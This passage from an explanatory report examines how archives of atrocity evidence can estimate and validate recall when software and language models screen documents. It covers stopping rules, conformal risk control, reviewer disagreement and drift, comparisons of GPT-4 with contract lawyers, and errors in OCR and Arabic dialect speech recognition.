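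In the tests on 21 collections, this rule missed the 95% target 3.3% of the time but saved only 15% of the reading. Its inventors acknowledge that it checks repeatedly without formally correcting for doing so. In simulations that began below the target, the rate of stopping too early was within 0.2 percentage points of the intended 5%, so the lack of correction seems to have little effect.

The rule saves the least work when relevant papers are rare. One collection had 47 relevant papers among 5,999. When researchers had found 45 of them, 5,029 papers were still unread, and the researchers had to rule out that three or more of these were relevant. That would take a random sample of about 3,200 unread papers with no relevant ones in it.

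Some newer methods replace the recall target. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, propose stopping screening when the papers found so far seem to answer the question. They tested this on 135 questions about the accuracy of medical tests, such as whether a test catches at least 75% of cases. Their better method stops when the margin of error no longer includes the threshold in the question. On questions of that kind, it found 42% of the relevant papers on average but reached the same answer as the full evidence 93% of the time.

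Medical studies of one test all estimate the same quantity, so another study usually moves the average only a little. An investigator who only needs to establish who commanded a prison may also want to stop this way, but a single order signed by someone else could overturn the conclusion. Fletcher and Stevenson call their rules heuristic, and wrong answers to 7% of questions would be a serious error rate in a criminal case. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) also moves away from recall and weighs the cost of more screening against its value for the decision. To apply its rules, an archive would first have to put a value on the evidence it might find.

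Another approach is to train software to choose the stopping point. *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (Bin-Hezam, 2025) uses one model for several recall targets and reports good results on six benchmark collections of medical, legal and news documents. These results don't guarantee similar performance on an archive of blurred scans and battlefield videos.

Among 96 medical, social and environmental reviews in which software excluded papers without a person reading them, *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found 57 that didn't say which stopping rule they used. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* recommends that reviewers who stop early state how confident they are that they reached a given recall, which archives could easily do too.

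### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control sets a cut-off score for items that people will read. Reviewers take a random sample of relevant items, called the calibration set, and see how many would fall below each possible cut-off. They then choose the highest cut-off that satisfies this condition, where *n* is the number of relevant items in the set:

- (relevant items below the cut-off + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ accepted miss rate

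The added 1 is there in case the next relevant item is a miss. With 29 relevant items and an accepted miss rate of 10%, two may fall below the cut-off, because (2 + 1) ÷ (29 + 1) is 10%. Under the simplest rule fixed in advance, reviewers would have to reach all 29 to certify a recall of 90%.

The conformal guarantee is weaker because it covers only average recall. If many teams each drew their own 29 relevant items and set their own cut-off, their average recall would be at least 90%, but about 43% of the teams would have a recall below 90%. An archive that sets one cut-off for one investigation is in the position of a single team, so its recall could be below 90% too.

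The method also depends on which errors it counts. *RetinaGuard* (2026), a system that decides which eye scans a machine can handle without a doctor, limits unsafe decisions as a share of all scans. An archive that accepted a 1% rate on that measure could miss every relevant item and still stay within the limit, because only 0.1% of its items are relevant. Calibrating on relevant items alone avoids this. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) takes the equivalent approach to detecting false answers by language models. It calibrates only on false answers, so the guarantee applies to recall.

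The original conformal risk control method works only if the errors it limits can't increase as people read more. Missed items meet this condition, but the share of false alarms can rise and fall. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) provides guarantees for such cases, which might help an archive that also wants to limit wasted reading.

In *Streamlining Conformal Information Retrieval via Score Refinement* (2024), the guarantee for a search system is also an average, taken over all the queries used for calibration and testing. If the IIIM calibrated a search tool this way on past requests, the tool could do well on most requests and still do badly on a particular prosecutor's. Error rates can similarly differ between groups of items. In *When accuracy hides risk* (2026), a study of surgical videos, the overall error rate stayed at the intended 10%, but the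 rate among videos on which experts disagreed was 17% to 21%.

### New drives and new questions

The methods that offer a statistical guarantee differ in what they hold fixed and what they leave to chance:

| Method | What it guarantees | Where the chance comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-in-advance rule | At least a 95% chance that recall has reached the target | Which items people draw for the sample; the archive, the question and the reading order are fixed |
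| Random reading after ranked reading | About a 95% chance that recall has reached the target, judging by simulations | Which unread items people draw once they abandon the ranking |
| Conformal cut-off set on relevant items | An average chance of missing the next relevant item no higher than the accepted rate | Which items are in the calibration set, and which relevant item comes next |

For the first two methods, "95%" describes how often the procedure works. If reviewers followed the rule in many archives, they would wrongly conclude that they had reached the target recall in at most about one in twenty. Once a particular review has stopped, its recall has either reached the target or not, so 95% isn't the probability that it did.

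None of the three guarantees covers a new hard drive. Suppose reviewers have found 1,800 of the 2,000 relevant items in the invented archive and certified 90% recall. A drive then arrives with another 1,000 relevant items, mostly on bad scans, and the software finds 200 of them. Recall across the enlarged archive is now 2,000 out of 3,000, or 67%. The 90% figure still holds for the old archive, but a prosecutor who reads it will probably assume it covers the new drive too.

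Conformal methods fail here because they assume exchangeability, meaning that the next relevant item is no more likely to be hard than those in the calibration set. A drive from a different prison, in a different format, breaks that assumption. Retraining can also break it, because it changes the scores. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes a check for medical systems moved to new patients. The check uses separate groups of the new patients to estimate prevalence, reset the thresholds and test the result. It reports the share of true cases released without review separately from overall coverage.

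*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* does not cover collections that grow during a review, which it leaves to future work. An archive can still certify each delivery separately, using a new random sample from it, but each certificate adds its own risk of error. The IIIM processed 96 batches of evidence in 2025. If it certified each batch at 95% confidence, up to five certificates on average could be wrong without anyone knowing which.

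Grouping deliveries by quarter would be more practical. To be 95% confident that all four quarters had reached 90% recall, and therefore that the year as a whole had, reviewers would need 98.75% confidence for each quarter. That takes 42 relevant sample items per quarter instead of 29. At a prevalence of 0.1%, they would have to judge about 42,000 items each quarter, which would take 700 hours at one minute per item.

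A new question changes which items are relevant, so the old certificate doesn't apply. The old sample is still a random sample of the archive, so reviewers can reuse it if they have kept it out of training. But they have to judge every item in it against the new question, including those they previously marked irrelevant, and they may find too few relevant items to certify anything without enlarging the sample.

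## How reliable are the human and AI judgments behind the numbers?

Every recall figure depends on people deciding which items are relevant. They often get this wrong, and they disagree even when nobody has made an obvious mistake.

In Blair and Maron's 1985 experiment, experienced searchers used combinations of keywords to look for relevant documents and stopped when they believed they had found at least 75% of them. They had found about 20%, according to *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024). The searchers could judge the documents their keywords returned, but they couldn't tell how many other relevant documents used different words.

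### Reading everything

Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, tested whether having people read every document solves this problem. They used data from the 2009 legal exercise at TREC, a search-technology conference that the US government sponsors. The exercise used 569,034 emails, of which typically about 0.6% were relevant to a given topic. That proportion is closer to an atrocity archive's than the proportion in most lawsuits is.

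The study covered five topics and two teams that used software, one from the company H5 and one from the University of Waterloo. Grossman and Cormack later explained that one method relied on written rules and the other on machine learning. On average, the teams read about 15,500 emails per topic, less than 3% of the collection. Their recall averaged 77% and their precision 85% (Grossman and Cormack, 2017).

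Law students and lawyers from document-review companies had judged samples of the same emails. From those judgments, Grossman and Cormack estimated that these assessors would have missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant emails, depending on the topic, if they had read the whole collection. The software teams missed between 13% and 33%, which is similar to the assessors' best results and far better than their worst.

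These results call for caution. Cormack worked at Waterloo, which produced four of the five software results, and both authors helped run the exercise. They compared two successful teams with ordinary reviewers, which can show that software sometimes beats exhaustive reading but not that it usually does. Nobody read all 569,034 emails, so the human result is an extrapolation.

### Two readers, two answers

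Researchers often measure agreement between two readers by overlap, the number of items both mark relevant divided by the number marked relevant by at least one. If one reader marks 40 items, the other marks 50, and 30 items are marked by both, the overlap is 30 out of 60, or 50%.

When relevant items are rare, the percentage of all items on which two analysts agree is a poor measure of reliability. In the invented archive of two million items, two analysts could each mark 2,000 items as relevant, have none in common, and still agree on 99.8% of the archive.

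Grossman and Cormack cite an experiment by Ellen Voorhees in which three sets of assessors judged the same documents, with overlaps of 42% to 49%. She concluded that a search system could not realistically do better than 65% recall at 65% precision, because people agree with one another only to that extent. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* gives more examples:

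| Whose judgments | Overlap |
|---|---|
| The expert and the first-pass reviewers in the opioid study | 32% |
| Professional reviewers in earlier studies | 16% to 35% |
| One expert judging the same documents at different times | 60% to 81% |

In the opioid study, the first-pass reviewers rejected about a third of what the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of what the reviewers accepted. The review's recall of 64% therefore partly reflects disagreement about what the request meant.

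If the expert in the last row of the table marked the same number of documents as relevant both times, his second set of judgments would have a recall of only 75% to 89% measured against his first. Reviewers can still see 99% of the relevant items by reading far enough down the ranking, but it would be unrealistic to promise that they will recognise 99% of them.

### Keeping the test apart from the review

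Errors are hardest to detect when the same people do the review and test it. Suppose an analyst mistakenly marks handwritten prison lists as irrelevant, and the software learns to rank them low. If the same analyst then reads a sample of the discard set, they will make the same mistake with any lists in it, and the test will miss the error.

Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, argue that a recall estimate is valid only if the judgments behind it are independent of the review. Lawyers often violate this condition by using the same decisions to train the software, stop the review and validate it. The paper's remedy is to build blind judgments into the review itself and compare its recall with what people would have achieved by reading everything. An archive could apply the idea like this:

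1. Staff draw a random sample from the whole archive and mix it into the analysts' ordinary queue. The analysts don't know which items belong to the sample, and staff keep these decisions away from the software.
2. A second qualified reader judges the same items without seeing the analysts' decisions or the software's scores.
3. Staff count how many of the items that the second reader considers relevant the analysts also marked, and how many of those the software would have selected for reading.

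Suppose the second reader finds 100 relevant items in the sample. The analysts marked 75 of them, so their recall would have been 75% if they had read the whole archive. The software would have selected 70 of those 75, so the actual review has a recall of 70%. Of the 30 missed items, the analysts missed 25 and only the software missed the other five. Better instructions for the analysts would probably help more than better software.

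Cormack and colleagues consider recall most useful for comparisons of this kind, because a different second reader might have found 80 relevant items or 130. Such comparisons seem fairly robust. In *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review*, Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017) looked for signs that chance or conflicting judgments could have changed how methods ranked in a 2016 TREC exercise, and found none.

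#### A test in an Irish lawsuit

The team behind the 2024 paper worked on a claim of about $1 billion over the accounts of a failed Irish insurer. In the study that Forrest cites, O'Halloran and colleagues report that ten barristers searched the 169,000 documents for ten broad categories, once with Grossman and Cormack's software and once with a leading commercial tool. For each category, the team planned to have an independent reader judge 400 documents from each of ten groups, plus 1,600 documents that neither tool had found. The ten groups differed in which tool had found the documents and how the barristers had marked them. The reader would not know which group any document came from. The lawsuit settled early, so the team completed this test for only six categories.

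For the commercial tool, the team also ran the usual elusion test on the unread documents. The barristers who had done the review read the sample first, and other barristers then read the same sample:

| Category | Elusion test, original readers | Elusion test, other readers | Blind test of all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% |
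| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% |

Changing the readers did not reliably fix the elusion test. In category 7 it made the estimate much worse, and in category 9 it turned a large overestimate into an underestimate. New readers of the unread documents can't correct mistakes the barristers made on the documents they had already judged. When a sample contains few relevant documents, a few different decisions can also change the estimate a lot.

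Grossman and Cormack co-wrote the study, and their own tool came out ahead in every category with a blind test. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, reports somewhat different results for the same tests. It puts recall in category 3 at 88% instead of 69%, which almost eliminates the elusion test's error there. In its figures for categories 1, 5, 7 and 9, the original readers' test still overstates recall by at least 15 points.

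### How reviewers drift

The paper by Harbison and colleagues is mostly about the barristers. They were experienced, earned commercial rates and knew that a court might rely on their work. Those working together on a category received the same briefing at the same time. Even so, they came to apply very different standards. Here is the share of documents that four of them marked relevant in successive batches for category 5:

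| Batch | Reviewer A | Reviewer L | Reviewer D | Reviewer J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 92% | 82% | 92% | 100% |
| 31 | 14% | 46% | 69% | 99% |
| 35 | 3% | 25% | 59% | 100% |
| 39 | finished | 3% | 15% | 97% |

Reviewer J did not get down to 10% until batch 52. Many stopping rules depend on how often reviewers still find relevant items, so the stopping point can depend heavily on who is reviewing.

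Harbison and colleagues found that reviewers gradually formed their own ideas of relevance, often from documents they had already read or from a phrase that seemed to go with relevant ones, even though the correct definition was in their briefing notes. They seemed to lose track of that definition more often the longer a review went on. Giving each reviewer 10% of a partner's documents revealed the drift quickly but didn't prevent it.

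Pairs of reviewers agreed on between 56% and 97% of the documents they both reviewed. The pair that agreed on 56% worked on a category where an earlier pair had agreed on 89%. Solicitors who knew the case well checked some of these documents and disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other. Reviewers also disagreed about documents that were not borderline. In one category, where they graded relevance on four levels, their grades were at least two levels apart on 20% of the documents.

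The software also influenced the reviewers. They seemed more likely to accept doubtful documents when their batches were full of relevant ones, and more likely to lose track of the definition when their batches included many low-ranked ones. In an elusion test, they knew that every relevant document they found would lower the recall figure. Because the definition of Category 6 was ambiguous, they could justify rejecting nearly everything in the sample, and the two elusion tests put recall at 98% and 100%.

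These observations come from a project with other aims, so they don't establish what caused the drift. As simple precautions, an archive can still mix discarded items with flagged ones, so that readers can't tell what answer anyone expects, and give every reader some of the same items throughout the review.

Giving reviewers fewer categories at a time can also make their judgments more accurate. In the lawsuit, the team combined 70 relevance categories into ten because it didn't expect reviewers to cope with them all. Reviewers became slower and less accurate as the number of categories grew. An analyst who has to tag every video by crime, location, military unit and suspect may have the same trouble.

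### When a reader overlooks 30% of relevant items

Suppose software sets aside 100,000 items, of which 1,000 are relevant, so elusion is 1%. Analysts read the other items and mark 4,000 as relevant. If they make no mistakes, recall is 4,000 out of 5,000, or 80%.

A reader now checks a random sample of 5,000 discards. The sample contains 50 relevant items, but the reader overlooks 30% of them and reports only 35. Elusion therefore appears to be 0.7%, with 700 relevant items missed and recall of 85%.

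The error grows if the analysts also overlooked 30% of the relevant items they read. The 4,000 items they marked relevant are then 70% of about 5,700, so they wrongly rejected about 1,700. True recall is 4,000 out of 6,700, or 60%, while the elusion test still gives 85%.

The 85% correctly measures the share of relevant items that the software put in front of the analysts. The reader and the analysts overlooked the same proportion of the relevant items they reviewed, so their errors cancel out in the calculation.

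If staff know how often a reader overlooks relevant items, they can correct the estimate. They might slip 100 known relevant items into the reader's queue. If the reader recognises 70, staff can divide the 35 relevant items the reader found in the sample by 0.7 to get back to 50. However, the known items are probably easier than average to recognise, since somebody has already done so, and the correction is therefore likely to be too small.

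Even a sample in which the reader finds nothing relevant is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reader may have overlooked relevant items. In the invented archive, finding nothing relevant in a sample of 3,000 discards gave a lower bound on recall of 48%. If the reader overlooks 30% of relevant items, the bound falls to 39%.

False alarms distort the result in the other direction, and they matter more when relevant items are rare. If the reader wrongly marks one irrelevant item in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 produces about three false alarms. Scaled up to the invented archive's discard set, these would give an estimate of nearly 2,000 missed items when there are really 200. A second reader should therefore check everything the first marks as relevant, with some rejected items mixed in so that the second can't guess the first reader's answers.

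### Language models against contract lawyers

Large language models can apply the same written definition to every item, which should reduce drift. *Beyond the Bar*, by Omrani, Yang and colleagues, reports one of the most favourable comparisons. It tested GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, both now several generations old, in an active American lawsuit. The researchers worked for Relativity, which was developing a product of this kind, and for the consultancy Redgrave Data.

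Contract lawyers had already reviewed about 118,500 documents. The researchers gave the models parts of the lawyers' original written instructions, without tuning them to the case, and had the models judge a sample:

| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Contract lawyers | 55% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89% | 61% |

Senior lawyers on the case judged 547 sampled documents, and their judgments were treated as the correct answers. They could see the contract lawyers' decisions and GPT-4's output while judging. Omrani and colleagues explain that senior lawyers normally settle disagreements this way, but it makes the comparison less independent.

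The contract lawyers' low recall depends mostly on documents they rejected and GPT-4 accepted. There were about 55,000 of these. The senior lawyers read 90, so each one represents roughly 600, and they sided with GPT-4 on 38. If GPT-4's output had misled the senior lawyers on half of those 38, the contract lawyers' true recall would be about 70%. GPT-4's recall would still be about 95%, but its precision would fall to 47%.

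The published counts also imply that about 45% of the documents were relevant and that GPT-4 flagged about 72% of the whole collection. High recall is much easier to reach when a program can flag most of the collection. The result is encouraging, but it gives little idea of how GPT-4 would do in an archive where one item in 1,000 is relevant.

The researchers left out files that didn't suit language analysis, such as images. They counted documents as irrelevant when GPT-4 gave a score that meant "not enough information". A few calls to the model also failed, and nobody noticed until later. In an atrocity archive, any of these problems could cause reviewers to miss bad scans and untranscribed recordings.

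### A favourable result and an unfavourable reanalysis

The opioid study has led to a more recent dispute. Keeling reports in *Results Are In*, an article on Relativity's website, that the company's generative tool, aiR for Review, achieved 88% recall, compared with 64% for a 24-person team that used an older active learning tool. Precision was 29% for aiR and 39% for the team. The aiR review took 18 hours of lawyers' time and the team's took 1,123. The test required legal judgment because documents counted as relevant only if they contained evidence about compliance with federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances.

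Cormack and Grossman argue in their reanalysis, *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, that this was an unequal comparison. In the team's review, a document counted as found only if the software selected it and a person then agreed. No one filtered aiR's choices in this way. Treating both tools alike gives these recall figures:

| Who makes the final decision | Older active learning tool | aiR |
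|---|---|---|
| The software | 97% | 88% |
| First-pass reviewers, after the software | 64% | 60% |

The older tool reached 97% by selecting over three-quarters of the collection, so the figure is less impressive than it looks. A better rival was S-CAL, an older type of classifier that Cormack and Grossman trained on 2,000 of the first-pass reviewers' decisions. It roughly matched aiR's recall and precision, and it agreed with the expert slightly more than those reviewers did (36% overlap, compared with 32%). On its stricter setting, aiR agreed with the expert still more, at 42%.

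Cormack and Grossman developed S-CAL, so they have an interest in the result too. The expert's sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so aiR's true recall could be from 78% to 94%, and small differences in recall mean little. Neither Keeling's article nor the reanalysis names the language model inside aiR, and its instructions remain confidential.

The second row of the table matters most for atrocity work. It shows that recall fell from 88% to 60% when first-pass reviewers had the final say over aiR's selections. A human check improves precision, but it can remove a lot of relevant material if the reviewers are less reliable than the software.

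#### Corrected or persuaded?

After judging his sample blind, the opioid expert reviewed again 151 documents that he had rejected and aiR had accepted. This time he could see aiR's reasons and the passages it cited. He changed ten of his decisions to "relevant". Keeling takes this as evidence that the tool can help an expert notice what he has overlooked.

Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that nobody can tell whether the expert was right to change his mind, because no second expert reviewed the changes. No one tested whether reading aiR's reasoning would also lead him to reject documents he had accepted. Adding the ten documents to the original 73 would put aiR's recall at about 89% and the team's between 57% and 69%, so the comparison would not change much. But rechecking only the documents that aiR had flagged could only improve aiR's score.

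Cameron suggests a better experiment, which would run in both directions and have a second, independent expert review the first expert's judgments. Until someone runs it, the people whose answers are treated as correct should record them before seeing the model's.

### Problems specific to language models

Investigators usually write an instruction, try it on some items, read the mistakes and revise it. Suppose a model misses ten of 50 relevant items in a sample, and four of the ten are memos that call prisoners "guests". The investigator adds that word to the instruction, and recall on the sample rises from 80% to 88%. Recall in the rest of the archive may hardly change if other prisons used other euphemisms. Because the sample was used to revise the instruction, it is no longer a fair test of it.

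Trying many instructions causes the same problem even if nobody reads the mistakes. If 20 instructions each had a true recall of 80% and their errors were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would score 90% or higher on a sample with 50 relevant items. Real instructions tend to fail on many of the same items, which lowers that chance, but the best of 20 scores will still usually be too high.

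HaystackID (2025), a document review company, compared settings for a generative tool on about 30,000 documents from its earlier experiments. Reusing the documents made the results comparable, but any choices the company based on those experiments may have suited these documents unusually well. The company also treated an earlier human review as correct, so a model's score would fall if it found a relevant document that the reviewers had missed.

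An archive can avoid this by drawing two random samples. Investigators can use the first as often as they like while writing the instruction. They should open the second only after the instruction, the model and the settings are final.

#### Different answers on different runs

Some language models can give different answers when they judge the same document twice. DecoverAI, a vendor of legal AI, warns that validation has to take this into account. Suppose an archive has 100 relevant items. A model always flags 80 of them, never flags ten, and flags each of the other ten half the time. Its recall averages 85%, but the items it finds among those last ten vary from run to run. Flagging everything that either of two runs selects would raise average recall to 87.5%, but would also produce more false alarms.

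Staff should therefore test the decisions from the run that screened the archive, because running the model again on the validation sample would test a slightly different set. They also need to keep the original decisions in case a court asks why nobody read a particular item, since a later run may not reproduce them.

#### Reasons that sound right

Omrani and colleagues had GPT-4 cite passages from each document and argue for and against relevance before it gave a score. Software can catch invented passages by checking whether each cited passage exists in the document. It is much harder to check whether the argument led to the score. DecoverAI notes that a model's written reason may have no causal connection with its decision.

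Removing the cited passage and running the model again partly tests the model's explanation. If the explanation for flagging a memo cites a sentence about moving detainees, but the model still flags the memo without that sentence, the explanation was at best incomplete. This test works better for flagged items than for rejected ones, because a model can't cite a sentence whose meaning it missed.

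Omrani and colleagues mention a blind study in which experts preferred a model's explanations to those of another human expert. Such explanations are pleasant to work with, but a reader may accept a wrong one because it is convincing, so they cannot replace an independent judgment.

The law firm Freshfields raises the related concern that a model may give too much weight to early patterns and fail to reconsider them when contrary evidence appears. This is mainly a risk when a model reads many items together to build an account of events. In the lawsuit, GPT-4 judged each document separately, so an early document could not influence its judgment of a later one. But it also could not detect when two documents were significant only in combination.

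### Violent footage, translation and specialist law

The reviewers in these studies read emails and business records, whereas analysts in atrocity archives may spend the day watching footage of people dying. They might understandably look away, turn off the sound or skip ahead, and any of these could make them miss a face or a spoken name. The studies can't show how many items they would miss as a result. The Irish barristers lost track more often as their reviews went on, even without such material, so archives have good reason to measure the effect. An archive could place known relevant items at different points in analysts' shifts and check whether they recognise fewer later in the day. It should use the results to shorten shifts, not to blame analysts for missed items, because fear of blame may make them reluctant to take part.

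Having two people judge each item helps less if both struggle with the same material. If two readers each miss 30% of relevant items independently, together they will miss only 9%. But if 20 of every 100 relevant items are too blurred or badly translated for either reader to recognise, and each reader misses another ten by chance, together they will miss about 21%.

Translation can also hide errors from the test. If a machine translation turns a coded reference to prisoners into an ordinary sentence about visitors, the screening model may reject the document. A validator who reads the same translation will probably reject it too, so the test won't count it as a miss. The test covers translation errors only if the validator understands the original language and works from the original scan or recording.

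Legal expertise raises a similar problem. Arnold & Porter (2026), a law firm, reports that review software has been less effective at finding privileged documents than responsive ones, so many lawyers still check for privilege one document at a time. Whether a document is privileged can depend on who wrote it, for whom and why, which its subject matter may not reveal. Command responsibility is difficult for similar reasons. A commander can be guilty of crimes by subordinates if he knew or should have known about them and failed to act. A duty roster or fuel receipt may therefore be important because it shows who controlled a unit on a certain day, but an analyst looking for descriptions of violence would reasonably reject both.

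Few archives could afford to pay a specialist in international criminal law to read 29,000 discarded items. Instead, analysts who know the language could flag anything that might show who was in charge, and the specialist could judge the flagged items and a random sample of those the analysts rejected. If the specialist finds relevant items among the rejected ones, staff can add them to the estimated misses and rewrite the analysts' instructions before the next sample.

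## Which misses does an average hide?

Recall is an average, and screening software rarely misses items evenly. In the invented archive, the review found 1,800 of 2,000 relevant items. Suppose 1,800 of the 2,000 are in the archive's main language and the other 200 are in a minority dialect:

| | Relevant | Found | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main language | 1,800 | 1,710 | 90 | 95% |
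| Minority dialect | 200 | 90 | 110 | 45% |
| Whole archive | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |

The dialect accounts for a tenth of the relevant items but more than half of the misses. If most of its speakers come from one region, investigators may have a much poorer picture of crimes there than elsewhere, while telling prosecutors that overall recall is 90%.

A random sample of the whole archive probably won't reveal this. A sample with 29 relevant items, enough to certify 90% recall under the simplest stopping rule, contains only about three in the dialect. Elusion, the share of discarded items that are relevant, doesn't make the problem obvious either. If a tenth of the archive is in the dialect, about 0.055% of the discarded dialect items are relevant. That is eleven times the rate for the main language, but it still looks negligible.

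### What a separate sample costs

To measure recall for the dialect, staff need a random sample of dialect items only. Certifying 90% recall requires 26 relevant items in the sample, slightly fewer than for the whole archive because the dialect has only 200 relevant items. At a prevalence of 0.1%, staff would have to judge about 26,000 items to find that many, which is more than 430 hours of reading at one minute each. The dialect group is a tenth the size of the archive but requires nearly as much reading, because the sample size depends mainly on how rare relevant items are.

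The readers also have to know the dialect. The IIIM works in Sorani and Kurmanji Kurdish as well as Arabic, but financial restrictions have left language posts unfilled, so it relies partly on outside interpreters and translators.

Discovering that recall is very low takes a much smaller sample than certifying that it is high. A sample of 10,000 dialect items would contain about ten relevant ones, of which the review would typically have found four or five. If its recall for the dialect were 90%, it would find five or fewer out of ten less than 1% of the time. An archive could run small checks like this on every group that causes concern, and keep the full-sized samples for groups with poor results.

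Staff can only sample a group if they can tell which items belong to it, and the software that often does this sorting makes mistakes. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI's speech model Whisper detected the language with 100% accuracy for Midwestern American English but only 61.4% for Malaysian-accented English. A recording with the wrong language label would be left out of the dialect sample and would probably have a useless transcript. Staff should therefore also sample recordings whose language label is missing or doubtful.

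### Scans and handwriting

The closest published test to atrocity work comes from Uruguay. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) ran 17 OCR programs on 175 pages from the Berrutti archive, a microfilm collection of over three million pages, mostly from the military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. They used only programs that run on local machines because the archive is sensitive.

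On the median page, the best program got 1.7% of characters wrong. Its average error rate was 11.2%, because it failed badly on a few pages. An average that high could come from getting 2% of characters wrong on nine pages in ten and losing almost all of the tenth. Some transcripts left out large parts of a page, and others broke off and repeated the same text over and over.

The newer programs, which are built on language models, also wrote fluent text that wasn't on the page. They added people to lists of names. They replaced some names with other people's, mostly in passages that were perfectly legible. Replacing a surname barely changes the error rate, since it is only a few characters, but a search for the original name will no longer find the page. Gardella and colleagues didn't measure the effect on searches.

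An average can also make a program look worse than it is. In *ATHAAR* (2026), a test on medieval Arabic manuscripts, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced 4,037 characters instead of 11 for a line with one stretched-out pen stroke. That single line raised the model's error rate for the whole collection from 18.9% to 74.3%. Staff therefore need to look at how errors are spread across pages before interpreting an average.

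Handwriting is consistently harder to transcribe than print. On historical documents in *CHURRO* (2025), the best commercial model's transcripts were 80.9% similar to the correct text for printed pages and 63.6% for handwritten ones. Reviewers in *Self-Conditioned Positional HNSW for Overlap-Aware Retrieval in Chunked-Document RAG Systems* (2026) accepted the extracted text of 95% of clean chat screenshots, but only 45% of handwritten or blurry captures.

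Errors like these reduce recall, the share of needed passages that a search retrieves. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026) compared searches of OCR text with searches of the correct text. Recall was about 22 percentage points lower with OCR text on very wide pages and 20 points lower on pages with several columns. A prison register may well have both features.

An archive should run such tests on its own worst pages. In *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026), a system got 76% of answers right from artificially degraded pages, but only 18% from real scans. The real documents were both dirtier and longer, so scan quality doesn't explain the whole difference.

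### Speech in dialect

Written Arabic is mostly Modern Standard Arabic, the language of news and official documents, but people talk in dialect. *Sada-ASR* (Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve speech recognition systems in October on 120 hours of recordings. The figures below are word error rates, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

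| System | Standard Arabic | Egyptian | Syrian | Lebanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sada-ASR | 5.6% | 9.5% | 20.2% | 25.0% |
| Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | 7.0% | 13.3% | 20.0% | 23.1% |
| Jais-ASR | 7.8% | 16.6% | 26.5% | 30.4% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 14.7% | 28.1% | 39.6% | 45.4% |

Sada-ASR belongs to the company that ran the test, a maker of voice agents for customer service. Its overall error rate was 11.7%, little more than half its rate for Syrian, because 42% of the audio was in Standard Arabic. Khaled and colleagues warn about this effect and treat each dialect's results as primary. An institution that keeps its recordings offline can't use Microsoft's cloud service, so the results for Jais-ASR and Whisper, which anyone can download, are a better guide to what it could achieve.

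Error rates are higher on other recordings. *Almieyar* (Ghahroodi, Madkoor and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve systems on recordings of people describing pictures in 17 dialects. The best system got 34% of words wrong in the Levantine group, which includes Syrian, and error rates for dialects within a single group differed by as much as 16.8 points. A validation sample labelled "Levantine" might therefore still be too broad. In *Arab Voices* (Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026), the lowest error rate among models that anyone can download was 10% for Standard Arabic and 75% for North Mesopotamian Arabic from Iraq.

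A wrong word in a transcript doesn't always mean a missed item. Dialects have no standard spelling, so some errors are only differences in spelling. A long interview about a prison will contain the word "prison" many times, and the software needs to catch only a few of them. But a ten-second voice message may have only one word that matters, and getting it wrong could mean missing the message.

The effect on retrieval can still be large. In *TRILOGUE* (2026), a test of fact-checking in three languages, transcription errors hardly affected searches based on English speech, but for Kazakh they lowered the share of relevant evidence among the top five results by nearly 12 points. The worst failures leave none of the original speech to search. *Zero-Shot Context-Aware ASR for Diverse Arabic Varieties* (2025) found that Whisper sometimes returned an empty transcript or invented a stock phrase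 such as "subscribe to the channel". Screening software would reasonably give either transcript a low score.

Some of the loss is easy to reduce. *Resource-Lean Lexicon Induction for German Dialects* (2026) added dialect spellings to keyword searches, which raised recall within the first 100 results from roughly 32% to 40%. Adding spellings doesn't fix a faulty transcript or a translation made from one.

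### Codes, pictures and crimes that people don't name

Even a perfect transcript may not contain the words that would make an item look relevant. Roitblat (2022), in *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery*, gives the example of a bribery case in which "chocolates" meant bribes. Lawyers may see many documents about chocolates before they realise this. Until they do, the software rejects those documents, the validator agrees, and none of them count as misses in the recall figure. Working out a code in effect changes which items count as relevant, so staff should then screen the archive again and rejudge the old validation sample.

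Telling a model to look for coded language helps only partly. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) gave several models a definition and examples, then asked them to find coded remarks in Chinese online reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most but had lower precision. *IYKYK* (2025), a paper on extremists' private vocabulary, describes an earlier test in which models explained 300 antisemitic code words better when the prompt defined that kind of code word. Customers and extremists write in public, so models may have seen their codes during training. A security branch's private euphemisms would probably be harder.

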